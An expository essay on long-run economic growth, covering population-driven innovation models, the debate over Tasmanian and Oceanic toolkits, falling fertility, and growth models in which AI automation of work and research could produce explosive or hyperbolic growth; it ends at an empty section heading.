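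N is the number of people who learn from one another, "loss" is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and "spread" is how much the copies vary. If the loss is six times the spread, skill improves in any group of more than about 230 people. For a harder skill, where the loss is nine times the spread, the group must have more than about 4,500 people. A society of 4,000 would therefore keep improving at the easier skill while gradually losing the harder one.

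In Henrich's model, doubling the number of learners adds a fixed amount to progress, whereas in Kremer's simple model it doubles the rate of progress. Even if Henrich is right, that doesn't establish the strong effect needed for a hyperbola with a scale exponent of 1.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the history and the model. They argue that bone points are the only tools Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians made things that were harder to make, including woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters. The disappearance of fishing is also uncertain. Henrich acknowledges a rival theory that the old fish bones came from seals' stomachs, in which case Tasmanians may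 never have fished.

This is a serious objection to the claim that small societies lose complex skills, but a weaker one to Kremer's theory, which requires only that small societies invent less. The mainland's much larger toolkit fits that theory whether Tasmanians lost the missing tools or never developed them.

As for the model, Vaesen and colleagues point out that population size has no reliable effect if people learn only from their parents or copy the majority. In many small societies, parents do most of the teaching. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that occasional learning from experts is enough for population size to matter. If people copy the best practitioner a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, skills change a tenth as fast, but the group size needed to maintain them stays the same. Field studies offer some support.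 Aka foragers in central Africa say they learned most skills from their parents, but boys also learn hunting from great elephant hunters.

### Counting tools across many societies

Pacific islands provide more cases than Kremer's five regions, and the ocean limited contact between the islands. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of 10 island societies around the time of early European contact. Kline and Boyd counted the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. In an example from the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying off clams counts as one part and a baited crab trap as 16. The number of kinds ranged from 13 on Malekula, in Vanuatu, to 71 in Hawaii, which had about 275,000 people. Societies with smaller populations generally had fewer kinds of tool, and simpler ones.

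The correlation alone does not show that population caused the difference, since better fishing tools could also have fed more people. Kremer avoids this ambiguity by using land area, but he has only five cases.

Studies elsewhere have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population alongside at least one other possible cause, and only two showed an effect of population. One was Kline and Boyd's. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard and colleagues, 2013), found larger and more complex toolkits in more populous farming and herding societies. In four of the other six, toolkits were related only to environmental risk. People may need more specialised tools to avoid going hungry where food supplies are less reliable.

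Henrich and colleagues object that several of the six negative studies reuse much of the same data and that one contains no test of the hypothesis. They also argue that the studies counted the wrong people. The theory concerns how many people share knowledge, and the hunter-gatherers of western North America traded over long distances and used shell money. One dataset treats nine neighbouring Shoshone groups as if each had developed its tools separately. The population figures are also unreliable. For the North Foothills Yokuts of California, the negative studies used a population of 360, while a review of the better census evidence gives 3,900.

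These are good reasons to discount the negative results, but they also make the hypothesis hard to test. Unless researchers measure contact between groups, they can attribute any negative result to knowledge from neighbours. Small, isolated groups with complex tools would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read, 2012) points to Inuit groups of only a few hundred people who maintained sophisticated hunting equipment.

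The effect of population on technology may also depend on how people get their food. *Tool use as adaptation* describes a pattern in which environmental risk better explains the toolkits of hunter-gatherers, and population better explains those of food producers. If so, the effect may have been weak for most of human existence and become stronger after farming began. A single equation for the whole period since one million BCE would then be misleading.

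Vaesen and colleagues also suggest that larger societies may have more complex tools because they can support specialists, such as blacksmiths, who have more time to practise. This matters for Henrich's theory of learning but much less for theories of growth, because a larger population would still lead to better technology by making specialisation possible.

Laboratory experiments can control who learns from whom. In one that Henrich and colleagues describe, participants saw how to make a simple tool with a low reward and a complex one with a high reward. Small groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make the complex tool. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes after seeing one, two or four earlier designs, and flight distance improved over successive rounds only for those who saw a single design, perhaps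 because more examples overloaded their memory. A review, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, still finds that skills are more likely to accumulate in larger or partially connected groups. The experiments make an effect of group size plausible, but they cannot show how strong it was over thousands of years.

### Whether better technology meant more people

Ashraf and Galor tested the Malthusian half of the loop across countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They used the time since a country's people took up farming as a stand-in for its level of technology, because societies that farmed earlier had more advanced transport, communications and industry in later centuries. They also measured how productive the land was, and controlled for latitude, access to water and differences between continents.

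The table shows the estimated effects of a 1% increase in the time since farming began and in land productivity. In each row, the density and income estimates use the same countries, between 26 and 31 of them.

| Year | Longer farming: density | Longer farming: income per person | Better land: density | Better land: income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.01% | +0.11% | +0.68% | 0.00% |
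| 1000 | +0.83% | +0.07% | +0.36% | −0.02% |
| 1500 | +1.34% | +0.16% | +0.58% | +0.04% |

All six effects on density are statistically significant and none of the effects on income is, as the Malthusian theory predicts. But the sample is small, so there could still be some effect on income. For 1500, the margin of error includes an increase in income of up to about 0.4% for each 1% more time since farming began. When Ashraf and Galor gave more weight to countries with more income data, the effect on income in 1000 rose to 0.12% and became borderline significant.

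Some hidden advantage might have caused both early farming and dense populations. To check, Ashraf and Galor used only the differences in the start of farming that the number of domesticable species predicted. In a larger sample of 96 countries, 1% more time since farming began raised population density in 1500 by 2.1% with this adjustment, compared with 1.4% without it. They had too few countries to repeat the check for income.

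The historical figures may exaggerate the contrast between density and income. The density figures come from an atlas by McEvedy and Jones, who inferred some populations from the type of economy, so part of the link between early farming and high density would come from their method. The income figures come from Maddison, whose early estimates rest partly on assumptions, though Ashraf and Galor cite his denial that he built a Malthusian view into them. Ashraf and Galor also get similar results for density using Maddison's population figures, but these may not be independent of the atlas's.

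Ashraf and Galor's results also show that latecomers to farming were catching up with early starters. In the full samples, 1% more time since farming began was associated with 1.9% higher population density in the year 1, 1.5% in 1000 and 1.1% in 1500. If the societies had been isolated and their growth hyperbolic, early starters should have pulled further ahead. Ashraf and Galor attribute the narrowing gap to diminishing gains from the original shift to farming. The spread of inventions between countries could also explain it, since most of these countries, unlike Kremer's five regions, were in contact with their neighbours.

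## Why growth stopped accelerating: the fall in birth rates

Ashraf and Galor found that up to 1500 better technology led to more people and barely raised incomes. In today's rich countries incomes keep rising, but women have too few children to keep the population constant. In this change, which demographers call the demographic transition, death rates fall first, so the population grows faster. Birth rates fall later, which slows population growth, and from then on richer people tend to have fewer children. Galor (2012) writes in *Fertility and Growth* that the transition has spread across the world since the end of the 19th century.

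### Population, births and output since 1950

World population grew by 1.8% a year in the 1950s and 2.0% in the 1960s, according to the series Kremer used. *Demographics of World* (StatisticsTimes, 2026) puts growth at 0.83% for 2026. Life expectancy rose from 46 years in 1950 to almost 74 in 2026, which would have sped up population growth if birth rates had stayed high.

The usual measure of births is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at the birth rates of a single period. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) charts United Nations estimates of the world rate, which fell from 4.97 in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20. *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations 2024) puts it at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990.

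The world may already have too few births to keep its population constant in the long run. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate in a 2026 paper, described in Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, that this requires about 2.20 births per woman. The UN projected 2.23 for 2026, but they calculate at most 2.19 after including recent birth registrations. They accept that the gap could be a measurement error. Either way, population will keep growing for decades, because the large generations born earlier are now having children.

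The table compares population growth with output growth. It combines Kremer's and Roodman's population figures with Roodman's output series, and uses the IMF's October forecast of output for 2026.

| Period | Population (% a year) | World output (% a year) | Output per person (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1970 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 1970–1990 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 1990–2019 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
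| 2026 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.3 |

Output growth dropped by 1.4 percentage points after 1970, but population growth averaged the same before and after, so slower population growth did not directly cause the drop. Output growth probably fell partly because some countries had been growing unusually fast while catching up with the frontier, as Roodman says of Japan. The fall in birth rates better explains why growth did not accelerate again afterwards.

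### How the feedback loop broke

Davidson argues that labour stopped being an accumulable input in developed countries around 1880, when extra output began to make people richer and better educated instead of more numerous.

In Roodman's example of an economy where capital, population and human capital all respond to output, and each has a 30% share in production, growth accelerates as long as β is below 10.

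Now suppose that population stays constant. If output, capital and human capital all grow at a rate x, capital and human capital contribute 0.6x to output growth, and technology must contribute the other 0.4x. Research spending grows at x, while ideas get harder to find at a rate of β × 0.4x. These two rates are equal when β is 2.5, so growth now accelerates only if β is lower. If schooling also reaches a limit, technology must contribute 0.7x and the threshold falls to about 1.4.

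If β is 4.0, Roodman's estimate for the United States, growth accelerates when population responds to output and slows when population is constant. The change in births is therefore enough to end the acceleration, even if research is no harder than before.

Population could not have kept pace with technology indefinitely in any case. In Kremer's fuller model, population growth peaks at a middling level of income, and technology eventually improves faster than that peak rate.

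Under the 1960 formula, population in 2000 would have been growing by 3.7% a year and on course to double in under 14 years, already close to the biological limit that AI Impacts describes. Falling birth rates therefore probably stopped population growth from accelerating only a few decades before biology would have.

### Why people had fewer children

Kremer lists several reasons why fertility might fall at high incomes. When wages are higher, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children, especially as women's wages rise relative to men's. People also get more education, and money may flow differently between parents and children.

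In Jones's model of the Industrial Revolution, fertility rises and then falls even though preferences stay the same. A higher wage lets people afford more children, but it also raises the earnings they lose by spending time on them. For poor people, a higher wage also reduces the share of income that goes to subsistence, which leaves much more for a family. This effect fades as wages rise, and eventually the lost earnings outweigh the other effects.

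Parents may instead be responding to the speed of technological change, as Galor and Weil (1997) propose in *Population, Technology, and Growth*. Children can learn what they need by watching their parents if farming methods stay the same for generations. When methods keep changing, that knowledge goes out of date, and schooling is worth more because it helps people judge and adopt new ones. Parents then have fewer children and educate each one more.

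In Galor and Weil's model, the feedback loop eventually ends itself. A larger population speeds up technological progress until educating children becomes worthwhile. A more educated population speeds it up further, which makes schooling more valuable still. At first, families are also getting richer, so they have more children despite the cost of schooling. Later, the shift towards education outweighs the effect of the extra income, and population growth falls.

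England's record fits this account. Average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 5.2 for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 for those born around 1900. Fertility peaked in 1871. Annual births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 then fell from 153.6 in the 1870s to 109.0 in the first decade of the 20th century. But incomes were rising too, so these figures cannot show whether parents were responding to their income or to the pace of change.

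High incomes alone do not easily explain the recent fall in birth rates. Fertility has fallen mainly in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, according to the abstract of Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's paper, given in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Qazinform reports fertility rates of 0.87 in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia in 2025. The much richer United States had a rate of 1.6 in 2024, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026). Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the usual explanations accounts for the pattern. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

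Whatever the cause, the fall looks likely to last. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that where women's lifetime number of births has become low, it has not recovered. Policies that encourage births can change annual birth rates a good deal while having little effect on how many children women eventually have. South Korea has spent about $270 billion on such policies over 16 years, and its fertility rate is 0.76 births per woman.

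### Why the result is exponential growth

Once population no longer depends on output, the research equation, in which technology's growth rate is proportional to S^λ × A^(−β), gives steady growth instead of accelerating growth. Suppose that the number of researchers, S, grows at a constant rate n. Then S^λ grows at λn, while A^β, the growing difficulty of finding ideas, grows at β times the growth rate of technology. Technology can grow at a constant rate only if these two are equal, which means:

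growth rate of A = λn/β

In semi-endogenous growth theory, λn/β is the stable long-run rate of technological progress. If technology improves faster than this, ideas get harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows, and growth slows. If it improves more slowly, growth picks up. The Malthusian economy had no such stable rate, because faster technological progress also raised n.

For example, let λ be 1 and β be 3, which is roughly the estimate for the whole American economy in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. If the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology grows by 1%. Researchers double about every 23 years and technology about every 70, so each doubling of technology takes eight times as many researchers as the last. If n then drops to 1%, technology's long-run growth rate falls to 0.33%. Growth takes about 29 years to fall halfway to that rate.

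A one-time increase in the number of researchers raises growth only temporarily. In this example, doubling the share of people who do research eventually makes technology 26% better than it would have been, but doesn't change the long-run growth rate. How long the effect lasts depends on β. When growth is falling from 2% towards 1%, it takes 14 years to fall halfway if β is 3, but 203 years if β is 0.2, the estimate for computer chips.

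The size of λ/β is uncertain. Kremer's estimates of 1.2 for λ and 0.6 for β make the ratio 2, so 1% population growth produces 2% technological growth. In the example above, the ratio is only 1/3. Kremer's ratio is higher because he assumed that modern economies had already settled at their long-run growth rate, so he had to attribute all of their technological progress to population growth.

### When the acceleration ended

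The date of the break depends on the series. Income per person at the frontier has grown at a nearly steady rate since about 1900. The growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s. World population itself stayed near a hyperbola until about 2000, the last year in Yakovenko's fit.

Growth stopped accelerating first at the frontier because birth rates fell there first. In England and Germany they began to fall in the 1870s, while population growth in poorer countries continued to rise for almost a century. The poorer countries added many people but few researchers at the frontier. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) argues that even in 1970 China and India were too poor to contribute much to the world's new ideas. Meanwhile, world output kept accelerating because population was growing and poorer countries were catching up with the frontier.

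Falling birth rates cannot on their own explain why growth at the frontier became steady. Frontier populations kept growing after 1900, only more slowly. If β were 0, as in Kremer's simplest model, technological progress would still have accelerated as the population grew. Growth could become steady only because ideas were also getting harder to find.

The size of the population responded last because it had risen above the 1960 formula's prediction and stayed above it into the 1990s. The table compares actual growth with the growth the formula required, and shows how far the population was above the prediction at the end of each decade.

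| Decade | Required growth (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) | Population relative to the formula at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.6 | 2.0 | 13% above |
| 1970s | 1.9 | 1.9 | 12% above |
| 1980s | 2.4 | 1.8 | 6% above |

Slate Star Codex's blog post *1960*, which popularised that year as the date of the break, says that population left its hyperbolic path in 1961. That is about a decade too early, because population grew faster in the 1960s than the formula required. The post's separate dates for the end of the economic trend, about 1900 in Britain and 1960 worldwide, are closer to the evidence.

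### Why American growth did not slow with its population

Roodman's main objection to explaining steady growth by population growth is that American population growth fell fourfold in two centuries while income per person grew at a fairly steady 1.7% a year. If λ/β had stayed the same and only the American population mattered, income growth should eventually have fallen fourfold too.

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* replies that the American population is the wrong one to use, because ideas cross borders. This is a good reason to reject the national comparison, but world population doesn't fit steady growth either. In Kremer's series, its growth rate rose from about 0.6% a year in the first half of the 19th century to 2.0% in the 1960s, and it has since more than halved.

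A better reply is that the number of researchers can grow much faster than the population. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) puts growth in research input at 4.2% a year, compared with 1.61% for the stock of ideas. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, showed that income can grow steadily at more than its long-run rate as long as education and the share of people in research keep rising.

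Jones later divided the 2% annual growth in American income per person since the 1950s into these parts:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The schooling figure reflects a rise in average schooling of slightly less than a year per decade, with each extra year making a worker about 6% more productive. The talent figure reflects the decline of discrimination. White men made up 94% of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60% in 2010.

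The split between research and population is much less certain. Jones assumed that λ/β is one-third and that the labour force grew by 1% a year, so population growth contributes 0.3 points. He attributed the rest of the growth in ideas to the rising share of workers in research. If λ/β were one-half, population growth and the rising research share would each contribute 0.5 points.

Most of these sources of growth must run out, because no more than 100% of people can work or do research, and nobody can stay in school forever. The amount of schooling Americans get has already nearly stopped rising. Investment in research, software and entertainment has grown from about 1% of GDP in the 1930s to over 6%, and it cannot keep growing faster than the economy. If only population growth were left, income would grow by about 0.3% a year.

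Growth already appears to be slowing. Annual growth in research employment was lower in the dozen or so years after 2002 than in the two decades before, falling from 3.2% to 2.1% in the United States, from 3.7% to 3.1% in the European Union and from 3.3% to 0.5% in Japan. American productivity growth, excluding the effect of extra workers and machines, fell from 1.1% a year in 1990–2003 to 0.6% afterwards. The theory predicts such a slowdown, though a single slowdown could have other causes.

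Jones's accounting answers Roodman for the period since the 1950s but does not cover the 130 years before. It also doesn't explain why several temporary sources of growth added up to about the same rate decade after decade. Jones suggests that a major new technology every few decades, such as electricity or the semiconductor, may have kept growth near 2%.

Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth. He also considers a model by the economist Pietro Peretto in which new firms spread research spending more thinly whenever growth starts to speed up. This would keep growth steady without relying on a coincidence. But the model implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, while many markets are becoming more concentrated. It also implies that banning new firms would send output to infinity.

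### If the population shrinks

If the population stays constant, technology keeps improving without limit, but ever more slowly. Jones shows in *The End of Economic Growth?* that technology and income level off if the population shrinks forever.

Suppose λ is 1, β is 3, and technology, A, is now at 1 and growing by 1% a year. Suppose also that the number of researchers falls by 1% a year along with the population. All future researchers together will then do as much work as today's number would do in 100 years. In the research equation, each year of work by today's number of researchers adds 0.03 to A³. A hundred years of that work adds 3, raising A³ from 1 to 4, so technology levels off at the cube root of 4, or about 1.59. Income per person ends up 59% higher than today.

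With Jones's other estimates (λ = 3/4 and β = 2), the gain is about 90%. Even if ideas never get harder to find, income levels off at 2.7 times its present level, which 2% annual growth would reach in about 50 years.

This result describes a limit that the world may never approach, because it requires the population to keep falling for centuries. Jones notes that groups with many children could eventually become a large enough share of the population to reverse the decline. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect world population to peak around 2056, almost 30 years earlier than the UN projects. The number of researchers could keep growing well after that, since China and India each have as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and many people in both countries have only recently had the chance to do research.

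## The theory of AI as a substitute for a growing population

If machines can do research, a shrinking population need not mean fewer researchers. In the Slate Star Codex post *1960*, Scott Alexander (2019), drawing on a conversation with Christiano, argued that growth stopped accelerating because the world could no longer turn money into researchers. More output had once meant more food, more people and more inventors. The machines of the Industrial Revolution did the work of many extra people, but they could not invent. If AI can, more output will again mean more inventors, restoring the old feedback between output and invention.

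Davidson makes the same argument with an extreme example, in which a company announces robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person. An economy could then use its output to build more robot workers, so labour would again be an input that can be accumulated. Explosive growth may not require machines this capable. In many growth models, it is enough that some quantity of machines, however large, can replace any worker. Davidson guesses that AI would have to greatly speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks, including research and putting new technology to use.

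*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) examines which kinds of automation would make growth accelerate. In some of its models, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date, while in others output becomes infinite by a particular date. The outcome depends on what the machines can do and what stays fixed.

### When machines do all the work

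Suppose machines, including robots and the computers that run AI, do all the work:

Y = A·K

Y is output, K is the stock of machines and A is the level of technology, measured here as output per unit of machines. If the economy spends a share s of its output on new machines, and none wear out, then:

growth rate of K = s·Y/K = s·A

In today's economy, adding machines without adding people brings smaller and smaller gains, because there are too few people to use them. If AI can do the work of people, each new machine supplies its own labour. The stock of machines then grows at the rate s·A even if technology doesn't improve, and that rate rises when it does.

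How fast technology improves depends on the research equation. Let λ be 1 and β be 3, close to the estimate for the whole American economy, and let research receive a fixed share of output. Research input is then proportional to A·K, which gives:

growth rate of A = c·(A·K)·A^(−3) = c·K/A²

where c is a constant. Dividing this by the growth rate of K gives:

(growth rate of A)/(growth rate of K) = (c/s)·K/A³

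If K grows more than three times as fast as A, the right-hand side rises, so A speeds up relative to K. If K grows less than three times as fast, the right-hand side falls and A lags further behind. The ratio therefore settles at one-third, and:

growth rate of A = (s/3)·A

This is the hyperbolic equation with a scale exponent of 1, so technology, machines and output all reach infinity after 3/(s·A) years.

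Suppose $100 of machines produces $30 of output a year, roughly the American ratio of output to capital, and the economy saves 20% of its output. The stock of machines then grows by 6% a year at first. The table starts with technology growing a third as fast as machines.

| Years after full automation | Technology (start = 1) | Growth of machines (% a year) | Growth of output (% a year) | Output (start = 1) |
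|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 24 | 32 | 256 |
| 43.75 | 8 | 48 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 50 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Each time technology doubles, the next 1% improvement requires eight times as much research input. But by then the economy has eight times as many machines, each twice as productive, so research input is 16 times as large and the growth rate doubles. A higher β would slow the acceleration without preventing it. The result also holds under the more cautious assumption that research input depends only on the number of machines, not their productivity. Technology then grows a quarter as fast as machines instead of a third as fast, but it still reaches infinity.

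Wear and tear matters more at the start. If 5% of the machines wore out every year, the stock would at first grow 1% a year instead of 6%, and the acceleration would take much longer to become noticeable.

### Growth from cheap workers alone

Explosive growth may not require better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider an economy that can buy AI workers at a fixed price. They start from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, they calculate, the computing power to match one worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. An economy that saved 20% of its output would then grow explosively, by 30% a year, though the growth would be exponential rather than hyperbolic.

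The result depends heavily on the price of an AI worker. If the brain does ten times as many calculations as assumed, which is within the range of expert estimates, the same formula gives growth of only 6%. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out wear, and acknowledge that if 30% of the machines wore out each year, the economy would have to save 40% of its output. By their own chip figures, the $15,000 pays for about one year of computing on hardware that lasts three, but their equation requires the full price of adding a worker. Tripling the price reduces growth to 14%, before any allowance for wear. However, they expect chip prices to halve every two and a half years, which would make AI workers ten times cheaper in about eight years. The calculation is therefore better evidence that explosive growth becomes possible at some price than that 2023 prices were low enough.

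Without new ideas, more workers might also produce only more of the same things. When a human population doubles, the number of customers doubles along with output. AI workers would produce for the people who already exist, so each person would have to find uses for far more goods. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this makes explosive growth harder if AI cannot speed up research, but they reply that giving everyone the living standard of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times with existing technology.

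### When only the software improves

In the software feedback loop, AI improves AI software, which supplies more AI research labour from the same stock of chips. This loop could move much faster than the whole economy because it needs no new factories, but it also stalls more easily.

Let A now be the efficiency of AI software and C the fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the amount of research labour is C·A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts this into the research equation, which gives:

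growth rate of A = constant × (C·A)^λ × A^(−β) = constant × A^(λ−β)

The constant on the right includes the fixed stock of chips. Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β, so r, the returns to research, must be greater than 1. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows because each improvement adds too little research labour to offset the growing difficulty of the next one.

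With a λ of 1 and a β of 3, doubling the efficiency of software doubles the research labour but makes the next 1% improvement eight times as hard, so growth falls to a quarter of its previous rate. With the same values, output in the fully automated economy still reaches infinity in finite time, because better technology there also raises the output that can be invested in more machines.

Erdil and Besiroglu show that in both cases growth accelerates if r + d is greater than 1, where d measures how much output rises when all accumulable inputs other than technology increase together. If doubling them doubles output, d is 1 and any positive r is enough. If there are no such inputs, as in the software loop, d is 0 and r must exceed 1. Finding an r of one-third would therefore count strongly against a software-only explosion but hardly at all against one that included the whole economy. Returns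 in AI software may differ from those in the economy as a whole, so researchers have to measure them separately.

### Partial automation and fixed land

The table compares several cases, again with a λ of 1 and a β of 3. It assumes that research receives a fixed share of output, except in the software loop, where research input is the AI labour that the chips can supply.

| What machines do | Research input after technology doubles | Growth of technology after it doubles | Acceleration requires |
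|---|---|---|---|
| All work, no fixed inputs | 16 times as much | 2 times as fast | r above 0 |
| All work, land and energy fixed with a 10% share | 13 times | 1.6 times | r above 0.1 |
| All work, land and energy fixed with a one-third share | 8 times | unchanged | r above 1/3 |
| Research only, people still make the goods | 2 times | a quarter as fast | r above 1 |
| Software research only, chips fixed | 2 times | a quarter as fast | r above 1 |

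Fixed land affects an automated economy as it does a Malthusian one, with machines in place of people. Erdil and Besiroglu put r at 0.32 for the American economy, and at that value growth accelerates as long as fixed inputs have less than a 32% share. This assumes that the economy can keep replacing land and energy with other inputs. If it cannot, their share will rise as they become scarce, and the acceleration will end sooner.

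If AI automates only research, people still make the goods, so output and spending on research machines rise only in step with technology. Aghion and colleagues find that output then reaches infinity only if β is below 1, the same threshold as for the software loop. Davidson thinks automating research would probably lead to explosive growth anyway, mainly because the automated researchers could work out how to automate everything else. He adds that returns in chips and AI software may be high enough for the number of AI systems to explode, even if research gets much harder in the rest of the economy.

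If machines make all the goods but people still do the research, the growth rate rises without limit but never becomes infinite. Suppose human researchers improve technology by 1% a year and the stock of machines again starts out growing by 6% a year. Output grows by 7% a year at first, and its growth rate takes about 160 years to reach 30%, compared with less than 40 years in the fully automated example.

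Machines may also do only some of the tasks in both goods production and research. The result depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In one standard model, machines receive a constant share of income however many there are. Growth accelerates to infinity if machines' share in research, divided by the non-machine share in goods production, exceeds β. Davidson put machines' share at about 40% in 2021, which gives 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, far below a β of 3. That share would have to exceed 75% in both research and goods production. A singularity therefore doesn't necessarily require full automation, though Davidson gives this exact threshold little weight because it disappears in more general models.

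It disappears, for instance, if some of the remaining tasks are weak links, meaning that output requires them and doing more of the other tasks cannot make up for them. In Davidson's example, machines bake the bread and make the cheese but a person has to assemble the sandwiches, so the number of sandwiches depends on how fast that person works. This may be why automation since 1900 has not sped up growth in frontier economies. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. They end up doing almost all tasks, yet growth stays steady and their share of income is only about a third.

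Partial automation could still raise growth for a while. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, people keep 10% of tasks and output rises 100-fold, which would be explosive growth if it took less than about 17 years. But the example assumes practically unlimited machine labour for the other 90%. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, so most of the gain could come only after new chips were made.

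### Where the infinity gives way to a ceiling

One limit is on technology itself. Once A reaches its maximum, if it has one, machines and output both grow at s times that maximum, minus the rate at which machines wear out. In the earlier example, if technology stopped improving at four times its starting level, growth would settle at 24% a year before subtracting wear. Growth would be exponential from then on, and would still run into limits on land and energy.

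Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the limits land and energy place on growth are distant. Buildings and roads cover about 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the sun supplies roughly 1,000 times as much energy as people use. They conclude that output could grow about 100-fold even without using land or energy more efficiently, and that growth would be explosive if it did so within 20 years.

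If growth starts slowly, a limit at 100 times initial output could end the acceleration just before growth reaches 30% a year. In the example that began at 8%, output has grown 100-fold after 34 years and is growing by 25% a year. More efficient use of land and energy would raise the limit, so the argument depends on efficiency as well as on the resources themselves.

The time each improvement takes also limits growth. Ord describes a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which the researchers who design faster chips are programs running on those chips. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But if designing and making a new chip always takes at least a month, the process reaches that limit after five doublings, and speed then doubles every month. It still grows about 4,000-fold a year,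 but exponentially rather than hyperbolically.

Ord shows that a feedback loop with a minimum cycle time cannot reach infinity by a finite date, however much each cycle adds, because only a finite number of cycles can happen before then. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each cycle multiplies the total by more than the last one did. He thinks AI developers are unlikely to be able to shorten their cycles towards zero. He considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI takes over more of the research and shortens the cycles, then become exponential but very fast, and then level off. It could level off well short of any physical limit, because a particular kind of chip or algorithm, or the supply of training data, might run out of room for improvement first.

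### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth and estimate how likely each is to prevent it, assuming that AI can do most or all of the work in the economy.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains are too large for worldwide limits to last | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Current use is far below the limits | 10–33% |
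| Automation happens slowly | Computing improves fast, and the last tasks bring the largest gains | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | Output could rise greatly with many tasks left to people | 10–33% |
| Statistics miss the growth | Official output figures have not been consistently too low | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | Cheap AI workers could raise output without it | 1–10% |
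| People prefer human service | The preference would have to cover a large share of the economy | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | 1–10% |
| Physics limits production | The limits are too far away to matter this century | 1–10% |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider each of the nine objections to explosive growth unlikely to succeed, but together the nine could easily be decisive. If the objections were independent, and each had the probability at the midpoint of the range they give it, the chance that none succeeds would be about 24%. They put the chance of explosive growth higher, at 33–66%. They argue that the objections tend to succeed or fail together, because AI that can solve problems well enough to get around one bottleneck can probably get around others.

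Their reply on regulation rests partly on history. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of important machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got machines, blueprints and workers out anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that a useful technology is hard to keep within one country, but weaker evidence that governments could not restrict AI at home, since England was using its machines as fast as it could. Erdil and Besiroglu argue more convincingly that as software improves and chips get cheaper, training powerful AI takes fewer resources, so enforcing a worldwide limit would require more and more surveillance. But a government can slow growth without limiting training, for example by requiring human supervision in hospitals and courtrooms, which would keep some tasks from being fully automated.

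Slow adoption is a stronger objection. If full automation raised output 10,000-fold over 80 years, average growth would be only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think the change could plausibly take 30 to 40 years at most. Spread evenly, the same increase would mean growth of 36% a year over 30 years but 26% over 40, so part of their range falls below the threshold. They reply that growth would be uneven. When tasks depend on one another, automating the last few removes the remaining bottlenecks, so most of the increase comes near the end, though this holds only if automation is eventually complete.

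A preference for human carers, athletes or priests could prevent explosive growth. Davidson replies that people differ, and a group without the preference could grow explosively and come to dominate world output. He also doubts that countries would let their spending on automated industries, such as weapons, shrink to almost nothing as a share of their economies. To support the idea that an economy could grow so fast, he notes that China sustained growth of nearly 10% a year for four decades and that people already manage businesses that grow by 30%. But neither example is close to a whole economy growing by 30%, and China was catching up with richer countries. Davidson thinks the chance that some bottleneck would prevent such growth is less than 50%, but says he spent little time on the question.

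### Davidson's probabilities and the case for steady growth

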